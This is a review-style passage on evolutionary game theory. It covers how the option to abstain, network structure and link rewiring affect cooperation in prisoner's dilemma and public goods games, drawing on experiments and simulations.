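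Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994) describe a dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns more than staying out and mutual defection earns less. A player should enter if it expects its partner to cooperate, whether or not it plans to cooperate. If everyone had the same expectations, cooperators and defectors would enter equally often, and the option to stay out would not favour either.

In the laboratory, Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, found that letting people choose whether to play raised total earnings and the relative earnings of those who intended to cooperate. Intending cooperators were more willing to play than intending defectors, though they were no better at recognising defectors. One likely reason for their willingness is the false consensus effect, a tendency to expect others to behave as one would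 oneself, which makes cooperators more optimistic about their partners.

Cooperators can earn more than defectors simply because they are more willing to play. Suppose that half the people intend to cooperate, that the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = −1 and S = −2, and that staying out earns 0. Cooperators accept 90 per cent of offers to play and defectors 30 per cent, and a game takes place only if both partners accept. Both types face the same mix of partners, and defecting earns more against either type, so a defector who accepts an offer can expect 1.2 from it and a cooperator 0.6. But cooperators accept three times as often, so they average 0.54 per offer and defectors 0.36.

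This mechanism does not work in the loner model, where cooperators and defectors both accept every game and only loners refuse. It also depends on a link between people's intentions and their willingness to play, which does not always exist. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, tested it with a public goods game that pairs of people played once. Each person had 20 tokens, worth 3 points each if kept and 2 points to both players if contributed. Each player earned 80 points if both contributed everything and 60 if neither contributed anything. In one version, players could decline the game beforehand, and in another they could withdraw after seeing what their partner had contributed. If either player opted out, both received 61 points.

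The option to decline beforehand did not raise contributions. Participants showed a false consensus effect, but their decision to enter did not seem to depend on whether they were cooperative or how optimistic they were. The option to withdraw afterwards raised contributions a good deal, because players used it mainly to retaliate against free-riders and their partners seem to have anticipated this. A player who can withdraw afterwards can threaten a particular partner, which a loner cannot do because loners decide in advance.

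### The experiment with students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the cycle on 280 first-semester biology students in twenty groups of 14. Each group played 57 rounds anonymously. In every round a computer picked six of the 14, who chose between playing and taking a sure €1.25. Those who played then chose whether to contribute €1.25, without knowing how many others had joined. The pool grew by a factor of 3.6, and the participants shared it equally. In the model's terms, n = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = 1. Each euro contributed returned 60 cents to each participant in a group of six and €1.20 in a group of three.

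During the first seven rounds the experimenters showed the students false results, with mostly loners in six groups, mostly cooperators in eight and mostly defectors in six. From round eight on, the results were real. The model predicted that students would mostly cooperate after seeing loners, defect after seeing cooperators and abstain after seeing defectors. In round eight the predicted choice was the most common one after each kind of false result (P < 0.004).

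Over the remaining 50 rounds, changes in the most common strategy from one round to the next went in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the other (P < 0.001). To show the cycle, Semmann and colleagues aligned the groups at the round in which one strategy first peaked and averaged the ten rounds from there. This alignment makes it almost certain that the strategy will then fall, but it does not determine which of the other two rises first. After a peak of loners, cooperators rose first, followed by defectors.

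The cycles in different groups were out of step, so the overall averages were steady. In the last 15 rounds, about 32 per cent of choices were to abstain, 29 per cent to cooperate and 39 per cent to defect. The model had predicted at least 42 per cent abstention and less cooperation among those who played. Over all 50 rounds, 43 per cent of those who played cooperated, against a predicted 38 per cent. Loners earned €1.25 per round on average. Defectors earned slightly but significantly more, at €1.46, while cooperators earned €1.32, which was not significantly different from the loners' average. These results roughly match the prediction that nobody does much better than a loner.

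The evidence for the order of the cycle is stronger than the evidence that volunteering raised cooperation. All twenty groups could abstain, so Semmann and colleagues could only compare their cooperation level with earlier compulsory experiments, in which contributions usually fall to almost nothing after several rounds. Boun My and Chalvignac (2009), in *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, ran a compulsory version alongside the voluntary one. They found that an attractive outside payment raised contributions and counteracted the usual decline, though Nosenzo and Tufano describe the effect as weak.

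### Objections to the loner

Some objections concern the income σ. In the basic model, cooperators' share of the central mixture rises in proportion to σ. With n = 5 and r = 3, it is about 5 per cent at σ = 0.2 and 48 per cent at σ = 1.8, but above σ = 2 nobody has a reason to play and cooperation disappears. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* reports a similar pattern in a model that also includes punishment and competition between groups. Voluntary participation raised cooperation only within a certain range of non-participants' payoffs, and cooperation dropped sharply above that range. In small groups, voluntary participation did not raise cooperation at any payoff.

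The basic model also assumes that loners have no effect on the public good, but in practice they often do. A patient who switches to private health care shortens the queues for those who stay. People who leave a shared resource may damage it or stop maintaining it. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (2024) argues that the mechanism has limited reach.

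How people join a group may also matter. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) reports simulations in which players looked at the reputations of a group's members before deciding whether to join. Cooperation could last if every member had to approve a newcomer, but not if groups were open to everyone who wanted to join. This is compatible with the loner cycle, in which players commit before they know anything about the group. But it suggests that the freedom to stay away may do little to sustain cooperation once people can seek out groups of cooperators, because defectors can seek them out too.

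A more technical dispute, over which strategies a model should include, began with attempts to explain punishment, in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. Punishment cannot easily get started in a population of defectors, because a single punisher loses payoff by punishing everyone around it. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, explain how loners remove this obstacle. Loners displace the defectors, and cooperators and punishers can then spread among the loners. With no defectors to punish, punishers earn as much as other cooperators, so they can become common by chance. Once they are common, defectors cannot easily return.

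That model had four strategies: cooperators, defectors, loners, and punishers who fine only defectors. David Rand and Martin Nowak let every player punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and loners, which makes 24 strategies, and cooperation collapsed. García and Traulsen (2025) argue in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that the collapse happens only if participants can punish loners. If loners can neither punish nor be fined, nine strategies remain, and cooperation under strong selection is as high as with the original four. They compared the three strategy sets using n = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, as in the example above.

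García and Traulsen do not conclude that the nine-strategy version is always right. If the public good is a group hunt, someone who hunts alone probably cannot see who contributed and so cannot punish anyone, but whether the group can punish the solitary hunter depends on the case. They object that half of the original four strategies cooperate and that defectors cannot punish cooperators, although people in experiments sometimes do this.

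Volunteering can also bring a lasting gain if combined with a small penalty. *The take it or leave it option* analyses a game in which defectors face a penalty and everyone may abstain. The population then reaches full cooperation instead of cycling, whatever the initial number of cooperators, so its members can earn more than loners. This requires only 1/n of the cost needed when participation is compulsory, where n is the group size.

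## Voluntary participation on lattices and random networks

When a well-mixed population plays the voluntary prisoner's dilemma in pairs, everyone ends up a loner. Szabó and Hauert showed in 2002 that cooperators, defectors and loners can coexist if the players sit on a network. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, cooperators survived at every temptation studied, up to T = 2. Without loners, cooperators at the same noise level die out once T rises slightly above 1.03.

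### Why each strategy displaces another

A player earns the following from one partner:

| Player's strategy | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | σ |
| Defector | T | 0 | σ |
| Loner | σ | σ | σ |

If either partner abstains, both receive σ. Szabó and Hauert set the noise level K = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, so a loner with four neighbours always earns 1.2 in total.

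Under these payoffs, a loner and its partner earn the same from each other, so loners do not beat defectors directly. Their total payoffs differ because of their other neighbours, who on a lattice often share the player's strategy. A cooperator among cooperators earns 4, a loner earns 1.2 and a defector among defectors earns nothing.

On a straight border between loners and defectors, each defector has three defecting neighbours and one loner, so it earns 0.3 against the loner's 1.2. A defector that compares itself with that loner becomes a loner with probability above 0.999. On a border between cooperators and loners, the cooperator earns 3.3 and the loner 1.2, so cooperators advance just as reliably. Defectors in turn invade clusters of cooperators wherever the border is ragged, as they do without loners.

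Cooperators can also recover from very small numbers. A single cooperator among loners earns the same 1.2 as they do, so a neighbour may or may not copy it, by chance. Once one does, the two cooperators earn 1.9 each, and the loners around them are almost certain to copy them. Two neighbouring defectors among loners earn only 0.9 each and soon become loners. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator hardly ever meets another cooperator, so it has no such advantage over loners.

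### Moving domains on the square lattice

From a random start, the shares of the three strategies swing widely at first and then settle down. By then the lattice consists of patches of cooperators, defectors and loners whose borders keep moving. Each site passes from cooperation to defection, then to abstention and back to cooperation. Distant sites are at different stages of this cycle, so the overall shares stay almost constant.

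Loners survive only above T = 1.026. They gain ground only from defectors, and at lower temptations there are too few defectors to sustain them, so the game becomes the ordinary two-strategy game. Canova and Arenzon (2017), in *Risk and interaction aversion*, repeated the simulation with all players updating simultaneously, on lattices of up to about four million players. They found the same behaviour, except that loners survived from about T = 1.013.

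### Population-wide oscillations on random regular graphs

Szabó and Hauert also placed the players on a random regular graph, again with four neighbours each. At moderate temptations the three strategies coexisted in steady proportions, as on the lattice. But above T = 1.485 the whole population oscillated, with most players cooperating, defecting or abstaining at roughly the same time. The swings were larger at higher temptations, and above about T = 1.82 they grew over time until one strategy died out.

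The final state then depends on which strategy dies out first. If the cooperators do, the loners displace the remaining defectors and everyone abstains. If the loners do, nothing stops the defectors from displacing the cooperators. With a million players at T = 1.8, about 87 per cent of runs ended with loners only and 13 per cent with defectors only. This value of T is slightly below the estimated threshold of 1.82, but the swings there are apparently large enough for chance to eliminate a strategy.

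Szabó and Hauert compared the simulations with the pair approximation, which tracks how often two linked players have each combination of strategies and treats more distant players as independent. It uses the number of neighbours but ignores loops in the network, so it makes the same prediction for the lattice and the random regular graph.

| Event as T rises | Square lattice | Random regular graph | Pair approximation |
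|---|---|---|---|
| Loners begin to survive | 1.026 | 1.039 | 1.049 |
| Whole population begins to oscillate | does not happen | 1.485 | 1.467 |
| Swings grow until a strategy dies out | does not happen | about 1.82 | about 1.85 |

The approximation works well for the random regular graph, which has almost no short loops, but it wrongly predicts oscillations on the lattice. Players have the same number of neighbours on both networks, so the lattice's steadiness must come from its local structure.

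### Why a higher temptation produces more loners

Raising T rewards only defectors, yet on both networks it reduces their share and increases the share of loners. Szabó and Fáth explain this with a simple model of cyclic dominance. Let C, D and L be the shares of the three strategies. Suppose that defectors displace cooperators at rate u, loners displace defectors at rate v, and cooperators displace loners at rate w. Then

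dC/dt = C(wL − uD)

dD/dt = D(uC − vL)

dL/dt = L(vD − wC).

All three shares stay constant when each bracket is zero, which requires

C : D : L = v : w : u.

The share of loners thus increases with u, the rate at which defectors displace cooperators. If all three rates are equal, each strategy has a third of the population. If u then doubles, loners rise to a half, while cooperators and defectors fall to a quarter each.

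A higher temptation ends up benefiting loners. It lets defectors displace cooperators faster, which leaves fewer cooperators to displace loners. Loners then become more common and displace defectors faster.

The rates are constant in this model, but on a network they depend on the shapes of the domains. The lattice simulations still follow the prediction closely, with both cooperators and defectors becoming rarer as T rises. The match is less exact on the random regular graph because the average share of cooperators rises slightly once the population oscillates.

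### What the players earn

In the well-mixed public goods game, volunteering allowed cooperators to survive but left the average payoff at the loner's income. Szabó and Hauert found an average payoff above the loner's 1.2 on both networks they studied, though far below the 4 that each player would earn if everyone cooperated. The average payoff was lower on the random regular graph, where cooperators find it harder to form clusters.

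Loners compete with the whole population when it is well mixed, but only with their neighbours on a network. There they can maintain their numbers by displacing low-earning defectors nearby, even when cooperators elsewhere earn three times as much as loners do.

Cooperators earn the most on average, even though defectors keep taking their territory. A defector does well only at the front between the two groups, where it has cooperators to exploit. One step behind the front, all its neighbours are defectors, and it earns nothing until loners arrive.

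### How a few random links synchronise the cycles

Szabó and Vukov (2004), in *Cooperation for volunteering and partially random partnerships*, studied networks between the lattice and the random graph. They used T = 1.5 and kept σ and K as before, but set the sucker's payoff to −0.1 instead of 0. In one version, they permanently replaced some lattice links with random ones, keeping four partners for every player. In the other, they kept the lattice but replaced each partner, with a small probability, with a random player for a single step.

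With permanent links, the whole population began to oscillate once about 2 per cent of the links were random. At that level, only about one player in thirteen has a long-distance partner. Each full cycle typically took around 50 Monte Carlo steps. According to Szabó and Fáth, the network starts to behave much like a random regular graph when about 10 per cent of links are random and roughly a third of players have a long-distance partner.

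On a lattice, strategies spread only from neighbour to neighbour, and random copying along the way puts different regions out of step. A long-distance link lets a strategy jump into a remote region. For example, defectors that are common in one region soon appear among cooperators far away, and loners later follow by the same route. With enough such links, all regions go through the cycle together. According to *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), these oscillations persist on small-world networks however large the population is, but on lattices they fade as the population grows.

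Temporary partners had a stronger effect:

| Share of temporary partners at T = 1.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.1% | Local cycles and steady overall shares |
| 1.1% to 2.1% | Stable oscillations of the whole population |
| Above 2.1% | Swings large enough to eliminate strategies |
| Above about 8.6% | Only loners survive |

One reason is that a defector with a permanent partner eventually loses income if that partner copies it, because two defectors earn nothing from each other. A defector copied by a temporary partner avoids this loss because it soon has its old partners back. Temporary links also let defectors appear deep inside clusters of cooperators, and loners deep inside clusters of defectors, whereas a cooperator that appears alone among loners gains nothing from the move.

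In both versions, random links lowered average earnings, because cooperators lost more than defectors gained. The losses were small as long as all three strategies survived. When only loners remained, everyone earned the loner's payoff of 1.2.

In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) studied a close variant of the loner game and suggest another reason for the steadiness of the lattice: its many squares, or loops of four links, keep the cycles local. At T = 1.4, replacing 3 per cent of the links made the oscillations only somewhat larger, while the random regular graph, which has almost no squares, had very large ones.

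However, squares cannot be the whole explanation. Szabó and Vukov found that the whole population oscillated with 2 per cent of links replaced, which leaves more than 90 per cent of the squares intact. The two results are compatible because the temptation matters too. With 3 per cent random links, the oscillations began only near T = 1.38, so T = 1.4 is barely above the threshold.

The update rule also affects when oscillations appear. In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks*, Wu, Xu and colleagues added long-distance links to a lattice without removing any. Players compared average payoffs, and could change strategy spontaneously if all their neighbours had the same strategy and payoff as they did. Under this rule, a defector surrounded by defectors always becomes a loner. Large clusters of defectors therefore broke up quickly, and high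 temptation produced only weak oscillations. Strong oscillations appeared at a low temptation, T = 1.02, with many added links, the reverse of Szabó and Vukov's pattern. At this temptation, participation was highest when players had about a 10 per cent chance of an extra link for each of their original four.

### Public goods on a lattice

In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert also put the public goods version of the loner game on a lattice. Each player's payoff came from one game with its four neighbours, in which up to five players took part. The pool again grew by a factor r, and loners earned σ = 1.

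Without loners, cooperators survived only if r was above 4.526. At that value, a contributor in a full group gets back about 0.91 of each unit contributed, and so loses very little by cooperating. With loners, cooperators survived whenever r was above 2, where a contributor gets back only 0.40 of each unit. Below r = 2, even a full group of cooperators earns less than a loner, so only loners remained. All three strategies coexisted when r was between 2 and 4.60. Above 4.60, loners died out because there were too few defectors to sustain them.

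The share of cooperators varied little between r = 2 and r = 4.60. Making the public good more productive mostly replaced loners with defectors, as in the well-mixed model.

Near r = 2, defectors were very rare, and cooperators and loners were about equally common in large domains. On a small lattice, the few defectors could die out by chance, and cooperators then displaced all the loners. Szabó and Hauert had to use very large lattices and prepare the starting arrangement carefully to keep all three strategies in the population.

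### How much loners add on a ring

Simulations show that loners and networks work together, but they do not separate the two effects. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, calculated both exactly for a ring and for a well-mixed population. In their model, players occasionally switch to a random strategy, and cooperation succeeds if cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run. With weak selection and a large population, this happens if

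θR + S > T + θP,

where θ depends on the network and on whether loners exist. In the donation game this becomes b/c > (θ + 1)/(θ − 1).

| Population | Without loners | With loners |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | θ = 1, cooperators never ahead | θ = 1.5, b/c > 5 |
| Ring, death–birth updating | θ = 3, b/c > 2 | θ = 4.5, b/c > 1.57 |

Adding loners multiplies θ by 1.5 in both populations, so the effects of loners and the ring on θ multiply together. The loner's income does not appear in the condition. If random switching produces loners more often than the other strategies, θ rises further and the required b/c approaches 1.

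These results depend on weak selection. When payoffs strongly affect reproduction, cooperation on the ring with loners requires b/c above 2, and under birth–death updating cooperators stay rarer than defectors as long as the loner's income is below b. The calculation also gives long-run averages when players can switch strategies at random, so it does not predict whether cooperators survive in Szabó and Hauert's simulations, where a lost strategy never returns.

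### Other ways of staying out

In the loner model, the partner of someone who abstains still receives σ. Shen and colleagues removed this payment. Their "exiters" take a small payoff and leave the partner with nothing, like a researcher who abandons a joint project. Everyone still ends up exiting in a well-mixed population, but on a lattice the three strategies replace one another in a cycle. For most values of the temptation T above 1.04, all three coexisted at any positive exit payoff up to about 0.49.

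At exit payoffs between about 0.49 and 0.52, cooperators took over completely. Exiters eliminated the defectors while a few cooperators remained, and those cooperators then displaced the exiters. Above T = 1.90, this range widened to between about 0.30 and 0.52. At higher exit payoffs, exiters eliminated the cooperators too.

The upper limit is close to what a calculation for a small cluster gives. In a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by exiters, each cooperator earns 2 and each exiter earns four times the exit payoff, so the cooperators do better only if the exit payoff is below 0.5. If loners surround the block instead, each cooperator earns 2 + 2σ and each loner earns 4σ, so the cooperators do better for any σ below 1. The payoff that a loner gives its partner thus makes little difference to the cycle but helps cooperators when staying out is attractive.

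On a random regular graph with about 5,000 players and T = 1.4, exit payoffs between 0.30 and 0.35 produced swings so large that the exiters died out and defectors took over. No cycle occurred on scale-free networks, where hubs mostly cooperated and players with few links switched between defecting and exiting.

Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment that points to a limit of exit rights. People who could leave the game did so instead of defecting. Cooperation rose as a share of the games played, but the total number of cooperative choices fell.

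Empty sites can also remove the loners' effect. Canova and Arenzon left random lattice sites empty, with σ and K as before. When between about 59 and 70 per cent of sites were occupied, the occupied sites still formed a connected network, but it was sparse and irregular. Loners then died out over a much wider range of temptations, up to about T = 1.5 at 65 per cent occupancy, and the outcome was the same as without them. At higher temptations loners survived again, and cooperators returned with them. If players could move into neighbouring empty sites, all three strategies coexisted even at low occupancy, but faster movement mostly favoured loners.

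Networks and well-mixed populations differ in a similar way in the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector. In *Evolutionary snowdrift game with loners*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues found that loners raised cooperation on a square lattice. In a well-mixed population, either cooperators and defectors coexisted without loners or loners took over.

### Abstaining some of the time

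A loner abstains from every game, but people who abstain usually do so only some of the time. Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention*, gave each player two traits, a strategy (cooperate or defect) and a probability of abstaining from any one game. The probability took one of nine values from 0 to 1, and players copied both traits together. The simulations used about 10,000 players on a square lattice with four neighbours each. In the main comparison, both partners earned 0.4 if either abstained.

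Cardinot and colleagues compared this game with one in which everyone always played and one in which each player either always played or never did. They measured effective cooperation, which weights each cooperator by the share of games it is willing to play. Effective cooperation was highest in the game with intermediate probabilities of playing, whether players updated simultaneously or one at a time. Players who always abstained died out in most cases with T below 1.9 and an abstention payoff below 0.8.

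Occasional abstention protects cooperators during the first steps, before they form clusters. When T = 1.4 and the defector always plays, a cooperator that also always plays earns 0 per game and the defector earns 1.4. If the cooperator abstains half the time, it earns 0.2 on average and the defector earns 0.9, which halves the defector's lead.

The same caution lowers cooperators' payoffs once they are among themselves. Two cooperators who each abstain half the time play each other in only a quarter of their rounds, so each earns 0.55 on average instead of the 1 they would earn by always playing. In the simulations, cooperators who abstained less did better once the first wave of defectors had passed, and the average probability of abstaining fell. But cooperators took over only at fairly low temptations with simultaneous updating, and otherwise continued to coexist with defectors.

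## Cutting and rewiring links

A player who abstains avoids defectors but also gives up games with cooperators, whereas a player who can rewire drops only one partner and links to someone else instead. In most of these models, a new link replaces each one that is cut, so the number of links stays the same. Players still always cooperate or always defect, and they still imitate partners who earn more. According to Perc and Szolnoki's *Coevolutionary games* (2009), two groups of physicists began this line of research in 2001 and 2002, and researchers have since proposed many more rules.

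### Defectors who leave defectors

Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, gave the power to rewire only to defectors. They placed 10,000 players on a random network with eight partners each on average, made 60 per cent of them cooperators and used the one-parameter payoffs. In every round, all players go through three steps:

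1. Each player plays with all its partners and adds up its payoffs.
2. Each player copies the highest earner among itself and its partners.
3. A defector that has just copied another defector cuts the link to it with probability p and links to a random player instead.

In the model of *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*, cooperators never cut a link, even to a defector that exploits them. The cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay, and the model assumes that these wishes cancel out, so the link stays. Two defectors earn nothing from each other, so both would gain by looking elsewhere.

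The rule still helps cooperators because a link that lands on a cooperator stays for as long as that player cooperates, whereas a link that lands on another defector may soon move again. A defector that links to a cooperator with a low payoff exploits it. If the cooperator has a higher payoff than all the defector's other partners, the defector copies it and starts cooperating, which adds 1 to the original cooperator's payoff. Cooperators with high payoffs therefore gain cooperating partners and become hubs.

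Without rewiring, the cooperation level in these simulations fell as T rose, and defectors dominated the network near T = 2. With rewiring, the cooperation level stayed above 0.8 for all T from 1 to 2, even at p = 0.01. The value of p mainly changed how long the network took to settle. The average excludes runs that ended with only defectors, which became more likely when fewer players cooperated at the start, so it does not reflect the risk that cooperators die out. Perc and Szolnoki therefore overstate the result when they describe it as practically complete dominance of cooperators.

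### Hubs and cascades

Once the network has settled, no two defectors are partners. Each defector has only cooperating partners and earns more than any of them. These partners keep cooperating only because each has a cooperating partner who earns more than the defector. For example, at T = 1.7 a defector with four cooperating partners earns 6.8, so each of the four needs a cooperating partner who earns at least 7. If the defector gains a fifth cooperating partner, it earns 8.5, and any of the five whose best-earning cooperating partner earns 7 or 8 copies the defector instead. Players who had been copying that cooperator may then defect too, and defection may spread further in the same way.

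Zimmermann and colleagues set off such a cascade deliberately. At T = 1.7 and p = 1, they let the network settle and then forced the highest earner, a cooperating hub, to defect. The cooperation level swung widely as defection spread, and the remaining high-earning cooperators gradually built a new hierarchy. Continuous noise also weakened cooperation because it sometimes made a hub defect by accident. A few hubs thus sustain a high level of cooperation, which can fall when one of them defects.

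Cascades also occur on fixed networks. Ebel and Bornholdt (2002), in *Co-evolutionary games on networks*, disturbed one player at a time on fixed random networks of 200 players, who could remember a partner's last move. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the resulting cascades stayed small up to T = 4. Between 4 and 4.7 they came in all sizes, up to the whole population, and above 4.7 very large ones became more common. In that model the typical cascade size depends on the temptation T, whereas on the rewired network it also depends heavily on who defects.

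### Links that both partners contest

The assumption that a cooperator and a defector cancel each other out is convenient but arbitrary. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) lets the two partners compete over the link. Every player wants to keep links to cooperators and drop links to defectors, so two cooperators stay linked. A cooperator linked to a defector wins the right to move the link with a probability given by the noisy imitation rule, as if the defector were deciding whether to copy the cooperator. Otherwise the link stays. Two defectors always break up, and the same rule decides which of them keeps the link. The winner connects to a random partner of the player it has left. Choosing a new partner this way requires little information and is often a good choice, because defectors also look for cooperators.

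The simulations started with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, all with the same number of partners. The hardest case was the donation game with b/c = 2, so T = 2 and S = −1. With 30 partners, half of them cooperators, a cooperator earns 0 and a defector earns 30. But the noise was high, at K = 200 (β = 0.005 in the original notation), so the cooperator still wins the contest against the defector with probability 0.46.

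The speed of rewiring, W, is the time scale of strategy change divided by that of link change. Each step updates a strategy with probability 1/(1 + W) and a link otherwise, so at W = 4 there are on average four link updates for every strategy update. With 30 partners per player, there are 15 links per player, so each link is selected for updating only about once in four rounds of strategy updating.

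When W = 0, defectors took over, as in a well-mixed population. With 30 partners and b/c = 2, cooperators eliminated the defectors once W exceeded about 4. On a fixed network with 30 partners each, the rule b/c > k would require a benefit more than 30 times the cost. This comparison is only rough, because the two results use different update rules and different measures of success. Santos and Pacheco had found earlier that hubs can sustain cooperation on sparse fixed networks, but many real social networks are much denser. In the network of film actors that Santos and colleagues cite, the average number of partners is 30.

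The critical W rises with the number of partners, because there are more links to rearrange. It also rises with the temptation T. Cooperators won at low T and small losses S even when rewiring was slow, and faster rewiring let them win harsher games too. In the donation game (T = 1 − S), with W fixed at 2 and 30 partners, the population switched from full cooperation to full defection at a critical T. This critical T was higher when payoffs had less influence on either copying or the contest over links.

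This dependence on noise is a weakness of the result. When noise is high, a cooperator with a low payoff has a nearly even chance of keeping its strategy against a defector with a high payoff, and a nearly even chance of escaping it. When payoffs influence these outcomes more, cooperators have to rewire faster to survive.

Rewiring also spread out the degrees, which had all been equal at the start. The distribution was fairly narrow at W = 0.5 and broad above W = 3, where some players had far more partners than others. The largest hubs appeared close to the critical W, where few cooperators survived and nearly everyone wanted a link to one of them. Above that value, players had more cooperators to choose from, and the largest degree fell again.

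### When faster rewiring hurts

In this contest, cooperation rose with the rewiring speed W and then stayed high. In a related model by Feng Fu and colleagues, cooperation instead peaks at a certain rewiring speed and falls when rewiring is faster. Lee, Malik and Mucha (2018) analysed that model with 1,000 players and an average of ten partners each in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*.

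At each step, the model picks a link between a cooperator and a defector. With probability w, the two compare payoffs and one copies the other. Otherwise, the cooperator drops the defector and links to a random player. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each u, while a defector gets 1 + u from a cooperator, who gets 0. The parameter u is the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b, so u = 0.2 means that the benefit is five times the cost. This is the donation game with c added to every payoff and the result divided by b. Adding c would make no difference if all players had the same number of links, but here it rewards having more links, because each one adds u to a player's total payoff.

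The pair approximation shows how cutting links affects strategies. If M is the number of links between cooperators and defectors, the number of cooperators changes at the rate

w M tanh[(average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors) / 2K].

Rewiring affects copying only by changing payoffs. Half the players cooperate at the start, so a typical player has five cooperating and five defecting partners. At u = 0.2 the average cooperator earns 5 and the average defector 7. Suppose that cooperators move half of the links they have with defectors before any player copies another. Half of the moved links go to cooperators. Cooperators then have 7.5 cooperating partners on average and earn 7.5. Defectors still have five defecting partners but only 3.75 cooperating ones, and earn 5.5. Copying therefore produces defectors if it happens before the rewiring and cooperators if it happens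 after.

If players only rewire and never copy, the network splits into a group of cooperators and a group of defectors, and the cooperation level stays at 0.5. Some copying is needed to convert defectors who have lost their partners, so at u = 0.2 the final share of cooperators rose with w at first, then fell to zero near w = 0.4. At u = 0.8 the advantage of defecting was so large that any copying reduced cooperation, and cooperators disappeared near w = 0.1.

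Santos and colleagues required their network to stay connected, so defectors could not split off into a separate group and keep defecting. This probably explains why very fast rewiring did not hurt cooperation in their model.

The pair approximation gets these patterns roughly right, but it often predicts the collapse of cooperation too early. Lee and colleagues therefore also tracked the numbers of cooperators and defectors with each combination of degree and number of defecting partners. This takes about 5,200 equations if players can have up to 50 partners. The larger system predicted the point of collapse much more accurately, though it was still wrong near that point. At u = 0.5 and w = 0.1, both methods predicted that cooperators would die out, but they survived in the simulations.

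The effect of rewiring speed also depends on how players copy each other. *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma* (2017) compares three rules that gave the same cooperation level without rewiring. When a random player considered copying one of its partners, fast rewiring helped cooperators. When a random player instead tried to pass its own strategy to a partner, rewiring did not help at all. When the model picked a random link, a moderate speed worked best. The likely reason is that a random player's partner tends to be a hub, and rewiring turns cooperators into hubs. Hubs therefore mostly spread their strategy under the first rule but mostly have to defend it under the second.

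### What triggers the cut

The models differ in the event that ends a partnership, and with it in how much a player needs to know:

| What triggers the cut | What the player must know |
|---|---|
| The partner defects | Its partners' current strategies |
| Another partner would pay more | Its own payoffs from each partner |
| The partner has a low reputation | How partners and strangers have treated others |
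| The player has adopted a new strategy | Nothing about the partners it drops |

Contests over links additionally require a comparison of payoffs, but so does imitation.

Perc and Szolnoki warn that some triggers decide the result in advance. If cooperators can seek out cooperators and defectors can't, cooperation unsurprisingly spreads, but nothing suggests that defectors are worse at choosing partners. The model by Fu and colleagues, in which only cooperators cut links, is open to this objection. The contest of Santos and colleagues is less open to it because both types dislike defecting partners and both may rewire.

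The two researchers behind the cascade study published a second model in 2002, in which players change partners based on their own payoffs. A player tries a random new partner. If this raises its average payoff, the player keeps the new partner and drops the one that gives it the lowest payoff. Perc and Szolnoki report that the population reached cooperative states in which no player could gain by changing either strategy or neighbours.

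In a 2008 model by Fu and colleagues, players chose new partners by looking for the best reputation among their partners and their partners' partners. A player's reputation grew with past cooperation. This raised cooperation significantly more than picking a new partner at random from the whole population, but it requires more information, since somebody has to observe and remember what players did to others.

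In *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2009), links change without players judging their partners, and the same rules apply to cooperators and defectors. A player who adopts a new strategy loses all its links except the one to the player it copied, as people may lose old friends when they change their way of life. Every τ Monte Carlo steps, each player also gains a link to a random player.

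This favours cooperators, as a star of players shows. At T = 1.5, a defector at the centre of five cooperators earns 7.5. As its partners copy it, they lose their other links, and the defector is left with five defecting partners and earns nothing. A central cooperator that converts five defecting partners ends up earning 5. When new links later connect the two groups, the cooperators have much higher payoffs and usually win.

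The groups need time to separate, so links must not return too quickly. In simulations with 10,000 players, cooperators took over completely up to T = 1.1 when τ = 1, up to T = 1.6 when τ = 10 and up to T = 2.2 when τ = 70. The best value of τ was about 70. When links returned at every step, the population behaved much like a well-mixed one. For long τ, the share of cooperators rose in jumps, separated by quiet periods while the groups were apart. Degrees stayed about as unequal as in the initial random network, so hubs cannot explain the result.

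Rewiring after a change of strategy can also produce hubs, if players choose their new neighbours by wealth. In *Coevolution of game and network structure* (Qin, Zhang and Chen, 2009), each of 1,000 players on a ring had four fixed links and one long-range link, which it moved whenever it changed strategy. Players mostly moved this link to rich players when cooperation was low and to random players when it was high. Each player also played against itself, which helps cooperators.

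At T = 1.5 the cooperation level was 0.31 with random choice and 0.77 with a strong preference for rich players. In single runs cooperation rose suddenly when one cooperator became the hub for about two-thirds of the population. Of the players linked to it, 99 per cent cooperated, while the cooperation level among the others stayed at 0.31. A defector can't remain the hub for long, for the same reason as on scale-free networks.

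Within a certain range, raising T increased cooperation, because fewer cooperators meant more rewiring towards the rich, which made a hub more likely to form. Qin and colleagues explained the jump by calculating whether a hub of a given size would grow. With a weaker preference for wealth, a hub kept growing only once it had 23 followers, and random linking rarely produces more than about 12 links. With the strong preference, a hub of any size grew. The calculation predicted a final size of 939 followers, compared with 669 in the simulation, so it explains why the jump happens better than it predicts the hub's final size. It also needed one fitted constant.

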